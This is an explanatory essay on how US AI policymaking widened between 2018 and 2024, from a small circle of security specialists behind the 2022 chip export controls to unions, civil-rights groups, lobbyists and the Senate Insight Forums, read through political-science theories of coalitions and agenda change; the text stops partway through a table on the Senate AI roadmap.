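# How AI policy in Washington widened from national-security specialists to many interest groups

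## What a policy coalition is and how one grows

Around 2020, a small number of people shaped most United States federal policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many were security specialists, meaning officials, think-tank staff and researchers who treat AI mainly as a matter of national security and rivalry with China. Others were frontier-safety specialists, who work on severe risks from the most capable AI models. Much of the effort went into export controls, the federal rules that restrict sales abroad, in this case of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. By late 2026, unions, parents' groups, churches, family-policy conservatives, opponents of data centers, state officials, trade associations and rival super PACs were also contesting AI policy. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

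Political scientists call the 2020 arrangement a policy subsystem, meaning the limited set of officials, experts and groups that regularly deal with one policy area. Subsystems are the normal way to govern. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) points out that Congress and the president can attend to only a few issues at a time, so communities of specialists handle thousands of others at the same time, mostly out of public view.

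An interest group is an organisation that tries to influence policy for its members, funders or cause without seeking office. Groups that coordinate on a policy demand form a coalition, even if their reasons differ. Members of a blocking coalition agree on what to stop but not necessarily on what to enact. Salience is the weight that the public or politicians give an issue compared with others. A frame is a way of defining what a problem is about. The same chatbot can be framed as a question of security, jobs or child protection, and a new frame may bring in people who had nothing to say about the issue before.

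### Who can decide

A venue is a place where officials can make a binding decision, such as an agency, a congressional committee, a state legislature or a court. AI has many venues and no single federal regulator. The Commerce Department writes and enforces the export controls on chips. The Federal Trade Commission acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Pentagon sets terms for what it buys. Congress gave these agencies their powers. A president can redirect much of their work by executive order but cannot use one to repeal a state law.

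Congress assigns bills to committees by subject. The commerce committees handle consumer technology, the armed services committees handle the annual defense bill, and the judiciary committees handle copyright and much of liability law. How sponsors frame an AI bill therefore strongly affects which members see it first.

States can legislate on consumer protection, employment, insurance or electricity without permission from Washington, and their attorneys general can sue. What works in one state can spread to others. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, attribute the tobacco settlement, which cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars, largely to legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others then copied.

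State laws stand unless federal law displaces them, which is called federal preemption. Floor preemption sets a national minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force. A state-law moratorium is a proposed period in which states may not pass or enforce AI laws. Congress could in principle impose one without writing any federal rule to replace those laws.

### Five accounts of how a closed area opens

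Conflict expansion is the drawing of new participants into a dispute. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, gives the example of a quarrel between Tom and Dick. If Harry joins in, the quarrel changes no matter what he does, because any change in the number of people changes the balance of forces. People who expect to win a small fight therefore try to keep it small, and ideally out of government, while those who are losing it appeal to public authority for relief.

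Applied to AI, Schattschneider's account implies that the side losing in a closed venue will be the one to recruit outsiders, and will do so after it loses. The account fits badly if the winners brought in the newcomers, or if unions and parents' groups came uninvited, each over a harm its own members felt. Schattschneider himself claimed less, telling his audience that a point of view "is not something that can be proved".

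He also thought that conflicts stay small when they are local and grow when they become national. If so, a company that asks Congress for one AI rule in place of fifty may escape the stricter states' rules, but it risks drawing far more people into the dispute.

Baumgartner and Jones call a subsystem dominated by one interest a policy monopoly. Outsiders are kept away by institutions with clear authority and by a supporting "policy image", a frame that most people accept. Nuclear power is their classic case. The subsystem around the Atomic Energy Commission controlled American nuclear policy from 1947 to 1974, according to *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems*. In the 1950s the public expected nuclear power to deliver electricity "too cheap to meter", a phrase Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*. Then opponents raised images of danger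 and environmental damage. People who had stayed away now felt qualified to intervene, and the monopoly began to collapse.

Such a shift can reinforce itself. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it began to move together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three initially caused the others to change.

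On this account, a new frame for AI should come first, then new groups, and then decisions should move to venues that suit the frame. Groups worried about children should appear before judiciary committees and state attorneys general, and groups worried about power bills before state utility regulators. If the newcomers arrived while nearly everyone still discussed AI as a security matter, or if they worked through the same offices as the security specialists, that would count strongly against the account. The child-protection frame may be a special case. Baumgartner and Jones class child abuse as an issue with no politically legitimate defenders, so opponents of a measure have no rival image to offer. AI companies can offer one by talking about innovation or China, but those arguments are awkward to make to grieving parents.

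Belief is what holds groups together for Sabatier (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, in a chapter he wrote with Christopher Weible. He sorts beliefs into three levels:

- **Deep core beliefs** concern human nature, liberty and equality, and the proper role of government. People acquire them largely in childhood and rarely change them.
- **Policy core beliefs** apply these convictions to one policy area: whose welfare counts there, how serious the problem is, how far government may override the market.
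- **Secondary beliefs** cover detailed rules and budgets, where compromise is easier.

People who share policy core beliefs find one another and work together for years. *Advocacy Coalitions*, a textbook chapter, quotes Sabatier's 1988 definition of an advocacy coalition, which requires both a shared belief system and "a nontrivial degree of coordinated activity". This is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "coalition". Members tend to see their opponents as more wicked and more powerful than they probably are, which Sabatier calls the devil shift. In the original version of the theory, major change needed a shock from outside the subsystem, such as a swing in public opinion or a new governing party. The 2007 chapter adds shocks from inside the subsystem and negotiated agreements as other possible causes.

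If Sabatier is right, an AI alliance such as one between a labor federation and a religious conservative organization should stay narrow and break up once its members discuss how much power government ought to have. A detailed joint program that lasted for years would be evidence against his theory, though perhaps not decisive. Sabatier allows that deep core and policy core beliefs do not always match. Some conservatives who generally prefer markets, for example, accept a good deal of government intervention against water pollution. He also studies change over a decade or more, and AI policy is barely a decade old.

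In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) asks when business gets its way. His case is the law on hostile takeovers. Takeovers can put thousands of people out of work, but the public rarely follows the law that governs them. Parties and legislatures mostly stay away from it too, so organised managers make the rules. Culpepper attributes the managers' influence to their superior lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators rather than to campaign donations.

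Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, restates the argument that groups with fewer economic resources could win where they attracted public concern, chiefly by drawing media coverage. He does not think that business always loses highly publicized fights. Swiss business associations lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but when they united against an inheritance tax, they presented it as a killer of small and medium-sized firms and helped turn opinion against it. He also finds that individual companies, especially technology giants, are displacing the old associations as the main source of business influence, which makes a united front harder to keep.

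AI companies should therefore win most often on matters that few voters follow, such as technical standards or the terms of a chip license, and less often on matters that many voters follow, such as children's use of chatbots. If they won equally often on both, the prediction would be wrong. Heavy election spending by AI companies would suggest that they cannot count on legislators' deference, because a company that could would have little reason to pay for it.

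In 1983 Bruce Yandle was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission and had spent years puzzled that companies sometimes defended costly regulations. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he explained this using the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers favor them because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, 16 years later, Yandle argued that lasting social regulation needs both kinds of supporter. The Baptists supply the public justification and help to monitor enforcement, while the bootleggers provide some of the money. Bootleggers also care about details that Baptists may overlook, because they want the law to stop legal Sunday sales but not Sunday drinking.

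His main example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, as did interests tied to high-sulfur coal from the eastern states.

On Yandle's view, an AI rule that passes and lasts should have a moral backer and a commercial one, and the commercial backer's gain should be visible in the rule's details, such as a size threshold, an exemption for existing products or a testing requirement that only large companies can afford. A lasting rule from which none of its supporters profited would be evidence against his theory. But a determined analyst can find somebody who profits from almost any rule, and Yandle remarks that bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere", so the prediction is useful only if one can name the beneficiary before the rule passes. *Bootleggers &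 Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another economist with government experience, adds that the kind of moral argument that wins can vary dramatically from one administration to the next.

Several of these accounts can be true at once. A losing side may recruit outsiders by changing how the issue is framed, and companies may then lose the advantages they had when the issue drew less public attention. Sabatier and Yandle are harder to reconcile, because Sabatier expects lasting cooperation to need shared beliefs and Yandle expects it to survive without them. Alliances of left and right over AI are the obvious place to test the two accounts, but they fit neither neatly. A union that wants limits on automation has a material stake and a church usually has none, yet both will speak in moral terms.

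### Taking part and getting results

A subsystem can widen because more groups take part in it by hiring lobbyists, testifying, signing letters, suing or running advertisements. It can also widen because more groups have influence, meaning that a law or rule ends up closer to what they wanted than it would have without them. Participation is fairly easy to count, for instance in lobbying registrations, but influence is harder to measure because it depends on a judgment about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

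Complaints about AI policy often combine objections to who takes part with objections to what is decided. Ulnicane reports in *Politics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* that, around the time of the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, more than 100 civil society organisations, experts and campaigners protested that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. Inviting more people would have answered part of that complaint without changing what governments agreed.

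Baumgartner and colleagues treat a place on the agenda as necessary for major change but not sufficient, because reforms often lose their force when decisions are made. Groups can also have influence with little public attention, as the managers Culpepper studied did when they got the takeover rules they wanted. And Harry, in Schattschneider's example, can change the outcome of a fight without getting anything he wanted from it.

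American institutions make it much easier to stop a measure than to pass one. Newcomers are therefore likely to win first by joining coalitions that block measures, as the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws suggests, and only later, if at all, by writing laws. As a sign of lasting influence, Baumgartner and colleagues point to new institutions that remain after public attention has moved on. An agency with a new statutory duty, or a permanent seat for unions on a body that sets standards, is better evidence of such influence than hearings are.

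## 2018 to 2022: a small circle of security specialists

Two measures in the defense bill enacted in August 2018 mattered for AI policy over the next four years. The Export Control Reform Act gave the Commerce Department permanent authority to restrict exports of sensitive technology. Another provision created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body to study how AI could strengthen American defense and security.

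The commission had 15 members. Leaders of the commerce, armed services and intelligence committees in Congress picked 12 of them, and the secretaries of defense and commerce picked the rest. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google were also members. The commissioners published their final report, about 750 pages long, in March 2021. They called for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI by 2025, and for much more federal money for AI research. They also recommended export controls to help keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

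Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in January 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which gives away much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of its members consider catastrophe from advanced AI one of the world's most serious problems. CSET itself mostly published conventional security research on chips, talent and China's military.

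Two older institutions belonged to the same circle. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank that has supplied many officials to Democratic administrations. RAND has done research for the Pentagon since the 1940s. The circle was so small that one person, Jason Matheny, worked in most of it. He sat on the commission, was CSET's first director, worked on technology and security in the White House in 2021 and 2022, and then became RAND's chief executive.

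None of these organisations could issue a rule, so they needed the National Security Council staff at the White House, who get departments to agree on security policy, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export controls.

### How the chip controls came about

The fullest account of the controls comes from The Wire China, a news magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025. Many spoke anonymously, and some were describing their own work and so had reason to make it look well planned. The sequence of events is still fairly clear.

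The first Trump administration had already tried something similar on a smaller scale. In 2019 it put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers kept selling to Huawei, arguing that goods made outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, an obscure provision that extends American jurisdiction to foreign goods made with the help of American technology. The Commerce Department could now stop TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, from supplying Huawei.

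Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China that its staff saw a chokepoint in the chip supply chain and proof that Washington had the legal tools to use it. In reports written at CSET, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan called on the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and the machines that make them. In September 2020, Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to support multilateral controls on those machines.

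By 2021 all five men had joined the Biden administration. Officials were told as early as the transition to start on equipment controls. Backed by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, the group then extended the plan to AI chips and added the foreign direct product rule to stop companies in other countries from filling the gap. Several former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect, who secured cooperation from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. Biden asked for narrow controls and had approved the plan by early 2022.

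Officials then spent months trying to persuade the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, to join. Meanwhile, Nvidia was preparing to mass-produce the H100, its most powerful AI chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August 2022, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. One former official said the exercises "clarified" the need to hurry but did not cause the controls. That month, the government privately told Nvidia that it would need licenses to sell two of its flagship chips to China.

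The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the full rule on 7 October 2022. It took effect in three steps.

| What now needed a license | Main limits | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment for China | Tools for logic chips at about 16 nanometers or better, and for advanced memory chips | 7 October |
| Work by Americans for Chinese chipmakers | Supplying or servicing equipment for advanced chip production, even if the equipment is foreign | 12 October |
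| AI chips and computers that contain them | Chips above set levels of both computing speed and connection speed | 21 October |

The restrictions covered an AI chip only if it reached two limits. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, gives these as 300 trillion operations a second and 600 gigabytes a second of connection speed. Training a large AI model takes many chips linked together, so the two-part test was deliberately designed to cover data-center chips but not those in video game consoles. For most license applications the bureau set a "presumption of denial", which CSIS describes as a legal license requirement that works as a ban in practice. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, judged that the restrictions largely deprived China of the computing power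 it needed to train AI at scale.

### Why the rule needed no coalition

Federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take public comments and answer them before the rule takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites two exemptions from these requirements, one for export controls in the 2018 act and a general one for military and foreign affairs. Because the rule served a military and foreign-affairs function, it also did not count as a "significant regulatory action", which would have triggered White House review of its costs and benefits. Since the bureau did not have to publish a proposal, it did not have to analyse the effect on small businesses either.

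The 2018 act included one route, for controls on emerging technologies, that required advance notice and comment. The bureau declined to use it, citing the "urgent need" to counter China. Kevin Wolf, a CSET fellow who had run export administration at Commerce under President Obama, told senators in February 2023 that the bureau had avoided that route so it would not have to seek comments first.

Outsiders could speak only after the bureau released the rule. It held a public briefing six days later, as ArentFox Schiff noted in *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022), and accepted comments until 12 December, when every part of the rule was already in force. Alarmed companies and allied governments called the White House, and Sullivan spoke to many chief executives himself. The three largest American makers of chip equipment hired a well-known lobbyist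 and sent letters to members of Congress and federal agencies. They had lost in a closed venue and were looking for help in a more open one, a move Schattschneider would have recognised. They found little help in Congress, where both parties supported the controls and many Republicans wanted stricter ones.

So the rule's supporters needed the president, his national security adviser and a few departments to agree. They did not need 60 senators, and they had no reason to offer unions, churches or consumer groups anything for their support.

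This case doesn't fit well with Culpepper's account of quiet politics, in which business does best when few voters are watching. Hardly any voters followed the performance limits for AI chips, and Nvidia still lost. It designed slower versions, the A800 and H800, for Chinese customers, but Commerce banned those too in October 2023. According to The Wire China, Commerce had first proposed to let Nvidia sell a chip roughly as good as the A800, but the other three departments and the White House refused. Unlike the legislators in Culpepper's account, who deferred to business managers, these officials had their own experts, and Commerce, the department most responsible for trade, was outnumbered. The equipment makers did somewhat better, and one person familiar with their lobbying thought they had persuaded many officials to accept narrow limits, which let them keep much of their business in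 China.

Specialists disagreed mostly about timing and allies. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) addressed why the administration had acted then, without waiting for other countries. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023), which CNAS also carried, called the rule a "risky gamble" because no other country had yet backed it. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow at the end of January 2023. People who thought the United States should not try to hold back Chinese AI at all had little part in this exchange.

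### The argument over effective altruism

Jacob Davis, a writer for the socialist magazine Jacobin, gave a less flattering explanation of why such a small group had so much influence. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) named "longtermists" as key players in the decision. Longtermism is the view, common among effective altruists, that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. A second Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), went further, claiming that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

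Davis's evidence came from funding, careers and publications. Open Philanthropy had paid for CSET. Matheny and Carrick Flynn had both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center of longtermist thought, and Flynn wrote a CSET brief on export controls for AI in February 2020. Khan had argued repeatedly for chip controls before he moved to the National Security Council. Davis also thought the rule's language about supercomputers and weapons could have come from a CSET paper.

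Much of this is right. The Wire China's interviews confirm that CSET alumni held the relevant posts and did much of the work, and Gregory Allen of CSIS told the magazine that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. In *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, an online discussion of the first article, one effective altruist accepted that CSET had been a major contributor but rejected Davis's claims that Schmidt was a longtermist and that the controls had devastated supply chains.

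The evidence is weaker on motive. A grant to a think tank does not show what each of its researchers believed, and a longtermist and an ordinary defense official would have written much the same passage about nuclear weapons and missile design. The administration also imposed the controls alone at first, which departed from what CSET's people had advised. Matheny had asked for multilateral controls, and CSET promoted a proposal by Wolf and Emily Weinstein for a new international regime that would reduce the pressure on Washington to act alone.

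Former officials give reasons that do not depend on effective altruism. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a 2025 interview, Chhabra argued that Chinese technology companies can no longer refuse to help their country's military and intelligence services, so chips sold to them will end up supporting both. In his view, the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead suited the years after the Soviet collapse, when no rival was planning to fight the United States. He credited Matt Pottinger, an official in the first Trump White House, with starting the effort. Sullivan told The Wire China that advanced AI would bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender.

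Chhabra's account also partly supports the critics. He recalled that the easiest argument to explain in 2022 was that China used such chips to model nuclear weapons. That was true, but not on a scale that export controls would much affect, and "a big focus" inside the government was where language models were heading. The published rule does mention AI for military decision-making, autonomous weapons and surveillance, but it discusses weapons design at length. Officials were therefore thinking further ahead about AI than a reader of the rule would have guessed. But an official could think about where language models were heading, and fear a Chinese military advantage, without any interest in the far future. Chhabra now runs national security policy at Anthropic, an AI company that supports chip controls, so his account is not disinterested either.

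CSET and the commission probably supplied the design and many of the staff for a policy that officials in both parties already wanted in some form. It is less clear whether the Biden administration would have restricted AI chips as well as equipment, and done so as early as 2022, without them.

Davis also makes two criticisms that do not depend on the officials' motives. *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (Davis, 2025) argues that the controls backfired by pushing Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to get more out of fewer chips, and that the officials responsible faced neither market losses nor voters. In response to the first criticism, Chhabra asks how much further ahead China would be if it had the chips as well as the talent and the electricity. Davis has a point on the second. Unelected specialists make many rules, but these specialists imposed a major change in relations with China without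 having to hear from the public first. Similar complaints soon followed about the congressional fellows whose placements the Washington Examiner described in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

### The groups that were already at work elsewhere

Civil-rights, privacy and labor groups had also worked for years on how automated systems affect people, but mostly in cities, states, courts and consumer-protection agencies. San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019. The same year, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue, a company whose software scored job applicants on video. The American Civil Liberties Union used an Illinois privacy law to sue Clearview AI, which had built a face-search tool from billions of online photographs. A 2022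 settlement barred Clearview from selling its database to most private companies. In California, unions backed a 2021 law against hidden work quotas in warehouses, where software often tracks how fast people work.

Their main federal result was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published on 4 October 2022, three days before the chip controls. It set out five principles:

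- AI systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- People should have control over their data.
- People should know when an automated system is affecting them, and why.
- They should be able to reach a human being instead where that is appropriate.

The office had spent about a year on the document, holding public panels and listening sessions. It was not binding and carried a notice that it was not government policy.

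Congress had given the Commerce Department power to ban exports, but it had not given the science office power to ban anything. Closeness to the president didn't account for the difference, since some of the CSET alumni worked in that same office. A binding version of the Blueprint would have needed new legislation or separate action by many agencies under older laws. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in 2019 that would have made companies assess their automated systems for bias, never passed.

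The evidence is mixed on whether talk of China crowded out these concerns. The 2021 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field, sorted AI policy papers from several dozen organisations by topic. The leading topics were innovation, international security and industry regulation, while ethics, equity and privacy were mostly secondary. This describes what think tanks and similar bodies chose to write about, which may differ from what members of Congress were discussing.

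In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected all 1,477 Twitter posts about AI by members of Congress from January 2017 to December 2019, along with about 4.9 million public posts with the hashtag #AI and 5,773 *New York Times* articles from the same period. He used keyword lists to mark each post and article for three frames: innovation (jobs, growth and research), competition (mainly with China) and ethics (such as bias, rights and safety). A post could have more than one frame.

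The share of AI posts by members of Congress that discussed ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, and by the end it had overtaken the share that discussed innovation. The share that discussed competition rose only to about a quarter. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, the security specialists had an institution with clear authority, at least over chips, but the policy image, or how the issue was understood, was already in dispute.

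Schiff then asked whether the public was driving this attention. He compared the weekly counts using a statistical model that accounts for each series' past pattern. In a week when public posting about AI rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large rise, members of Congress posted about 22 percent more on AI than usual. The effect in the other direction was only about 2 percent. He also used a second model, which included the newspaper, to test whether one group's posts predicted another's in later weeks, and got similar results.

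When Schiff separated the frames, he found a clear link only for innovation, at about 20 percent. The estimate for ethics was 13 percent, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the estimate for competition was under 4 percent. Although members of Congress were talking much more about the ethics of AI, ordinary users of the hashtag do not seem to have been the reason. Schiff suggests that members may have relied only on experts for military and geopolitical questions, though he did not test this. That explanation would fit the way the chip controls came about.

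He interprets the numbers cautiously. Outside events could have moved the public and Congress at the same time. Members of Congress together posted about AI fewer than seven times a week, so a 22 percent rise means one or two extra posts. People who use #AI are also not representative of the public and are probably keener on the technology than most. His data end three years before ChatGPT's release, when few Americans had talked to a chatbot or had a reason to ask their representative about one.

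## 2023 and 2024: Congress takes up AI and lobbyists follow

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Members of Congress could try it themselves, and by the spring of 2023 several committees had taken an interest in AI.

The best-known hearing took place on 16 May 2023, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses. Companies rarely ask senators for their own regulator, and his proposal dominated the coverage. The industry was publicly divided from the start. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside Altman, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

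Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, many leading researchers and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Senators were now asking witnesses about the central worry of frontier-safety specialists, who had until then worked mostly out of public view.

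Schattschneider's account, in which the losing side widens a fight, doesn't fit these months well. The Judiciary Committee was reacting to a consumer product, and the chip companies that had lost over export controls did not bring the committee in. The company that made the product came and asked for rules.

Without waiting for Congress, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, which assigned over 100 tasks to more than 50 federal bodies. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) counted the tasks by subject.

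| Subject | Tasks | Federal bodies involved |
|---|---|---|
| The government's own use of AI | 29 | 40 |
| Safety and security | 27 | 30 |
| Innovation and competition | 21 | 10 |
| Bias and civil rights | 9 | 8 |
| Consumer protection | 9 | 5 |
| Privacy | 6 | 9 |
| International leadership | 6 | 7 |
| Support for workers | 4 | 2 |

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the chip controls had come from different offices a year earlier, but Biden now put both sets of concerns into one document. The counts are only a loose guide to his priorities, as Chun and colleagues acknowledge, since one task can matter more than twenty others. The most important new duty for private companies was to tell the government when they were training very powerful models and how their safety tests had gone. Biden based that duty on the Defense Production Act, a security law from the Korean War. It was the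 strongest legal power he used, even though the document covered many subjects besides security.

### The Insight Forums

Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. With Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, he hosted nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Miller (2023) listed the attendees and interviewed many of them afterwards for *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

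| Date | Subject | Guests | Some of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening session | 22 | Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg; the AFL-CIO labor federation; the Writers Guild |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; the NAACP |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | Microsoft and Mastercard; five unions |
| 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | Clearview AI; the National Fair Housing Alliance |
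| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Google and Facebook; officials from Michigan and Utah |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Match Group; the consumer group Public Knowledge |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | Sony Music; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA |
| 6 December | Long-term risks | 17 | OpenAI and Anthropic; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | Palantir; Eric Schmidt; the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) |

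That makes 165 guests if people who came twice are counted twice, the same figure Fortune (2023) gives. After six sessions, Miller classified 44 of the 108 guests as from industry, nearly 40 as from civil society and 14 as from universities. The civil-society category is broad and includes think tanks of left and right, unions and civil-rights groups. Thirteen of the first 127 guests came from unions.

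This group was much broader than the one involved in the chip controls, but it included no churches and no groups that opposed data centers. Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for families, came closest to representing parents.

Invited guests could still get little chance to make their case. More than 65 senators came to the first session, where about 60 percent of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies, and the senators could not ask questions. When Schumer asked whether government had a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand, but this did not commit them to any specific policy. At the session on high-impact uses, 16 people shared two hours. Dominique Harrison, who works on racial equity, wanted to say more about discrimination in lending but did not get another turn. Several people in the room told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, the face-search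 company, got a notable amount of time.

At the session on long-term risks, Schumer gave each guest 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)", slang for the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, noticed that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the question. Others argued that governments would handle distant dangers better if they first dealt with discrimination and disinformation.

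The national-security specialists returned for the last session, which was on defense. Schmidt attended, as did people from CSET, CSIS and CNAS and the heads of several defense companies. One union and two civil-liberties groups were there to disagree with them. Schumer mentioned China or the Chinese eight times in about 450 words of opening remarks and put his first questions to Schmidt. The widening was therefore uneven, with unions holding a third of the seats when the subject was jobs and almost none when it was defense.

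### The dispute over congressional fellows

During the forums, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government offices and pays their salaries, as a 1970 law permits. Open Philanthropy, the funder behind CSET, had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was working with Josh Hawley, a Republican, on a plan to license AI companies.

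Deborah Raji, an AI researcher who had attended the first forum, feared that the fellows would turn Congress toward speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors, and both companies had financial and personal ties to Open Philanthropy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, thought congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder wants particular policies.

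Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but he did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, rejected the idea that anyone was acting for financial gain. He argued that licensing would burden the richest companies most, because only they were building the dangerous models.

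The documents are inconclusive. In 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. There was certainly a push for licensing. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a proposal that he said he had already shared with about 40 congressional staff members. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing that June, so Open Philanthropy's friends in industry were not all asking for the same thing.

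Nearly everyone agreed that the fellows were welcome because Congress had very few staff who understood AI. An office without an expert of its own will probably listen to one it doesn't have to pay.

### Industry gains ground

By the spring of 2024, Politico was reporting that a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta had gained ground against the frontier-safety specialists. Its participants included Nvidia, Andreessen's investment firm and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The campaign's lobbyists presented AI as a business opportunity and warned that strict safety rules for AI developers would hand America's lead to China. Security specialists had earlier used the same rivalry with China to justify restrictions on Nvidia.

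Some members of Congress had changed their tone. Lieu had signed the extinction statement and once called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI, but he now said he would need to know the specific threat before he could legislate. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies.

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2022, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* found that only about a fifth of the lobbyists worked for technology companies. Many of the rest represented banks, healthcare companies and telecommunications firms, which mostly buy AI or are concerned about it.

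Lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News that the industry's campaign had worked, because no bill to regulate AI had moved. That is weak evidence, since most bills fail without lobbyists opposing them. The change in individual members is better evidence, but it may have another cause. Young thought that people became more comfortable with what the government had already done as they learned more about the models. But lobbyists did much of the teaching, so the two explanations overlap.

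### Whose requests reached the roadmap

The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page "roadmap" of non-binding advice to Senate committees.

Three weeks earlier, more than 80 organisations had signed a letter asking Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which had recently set up an AI Safety Institute. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), one of the letter's organisers, listed OpenAI, Palantir, the ACLU and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among the signatories. These groups disagreed about almost everything else in AI policy, but they all supported the $48 million budget line because they wanted competent people to write tests and standards, whatever Congress later did with them.

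| Who asked | What they wanted | What the senators wrote |
|---|---|---|
| The National Security Commission on AI and guests at the innovation session | $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation | Reach that level as soon as possible |
| The 80 organisations | Money for NIST's AI work | Fund it, including the AI Safety Institute |
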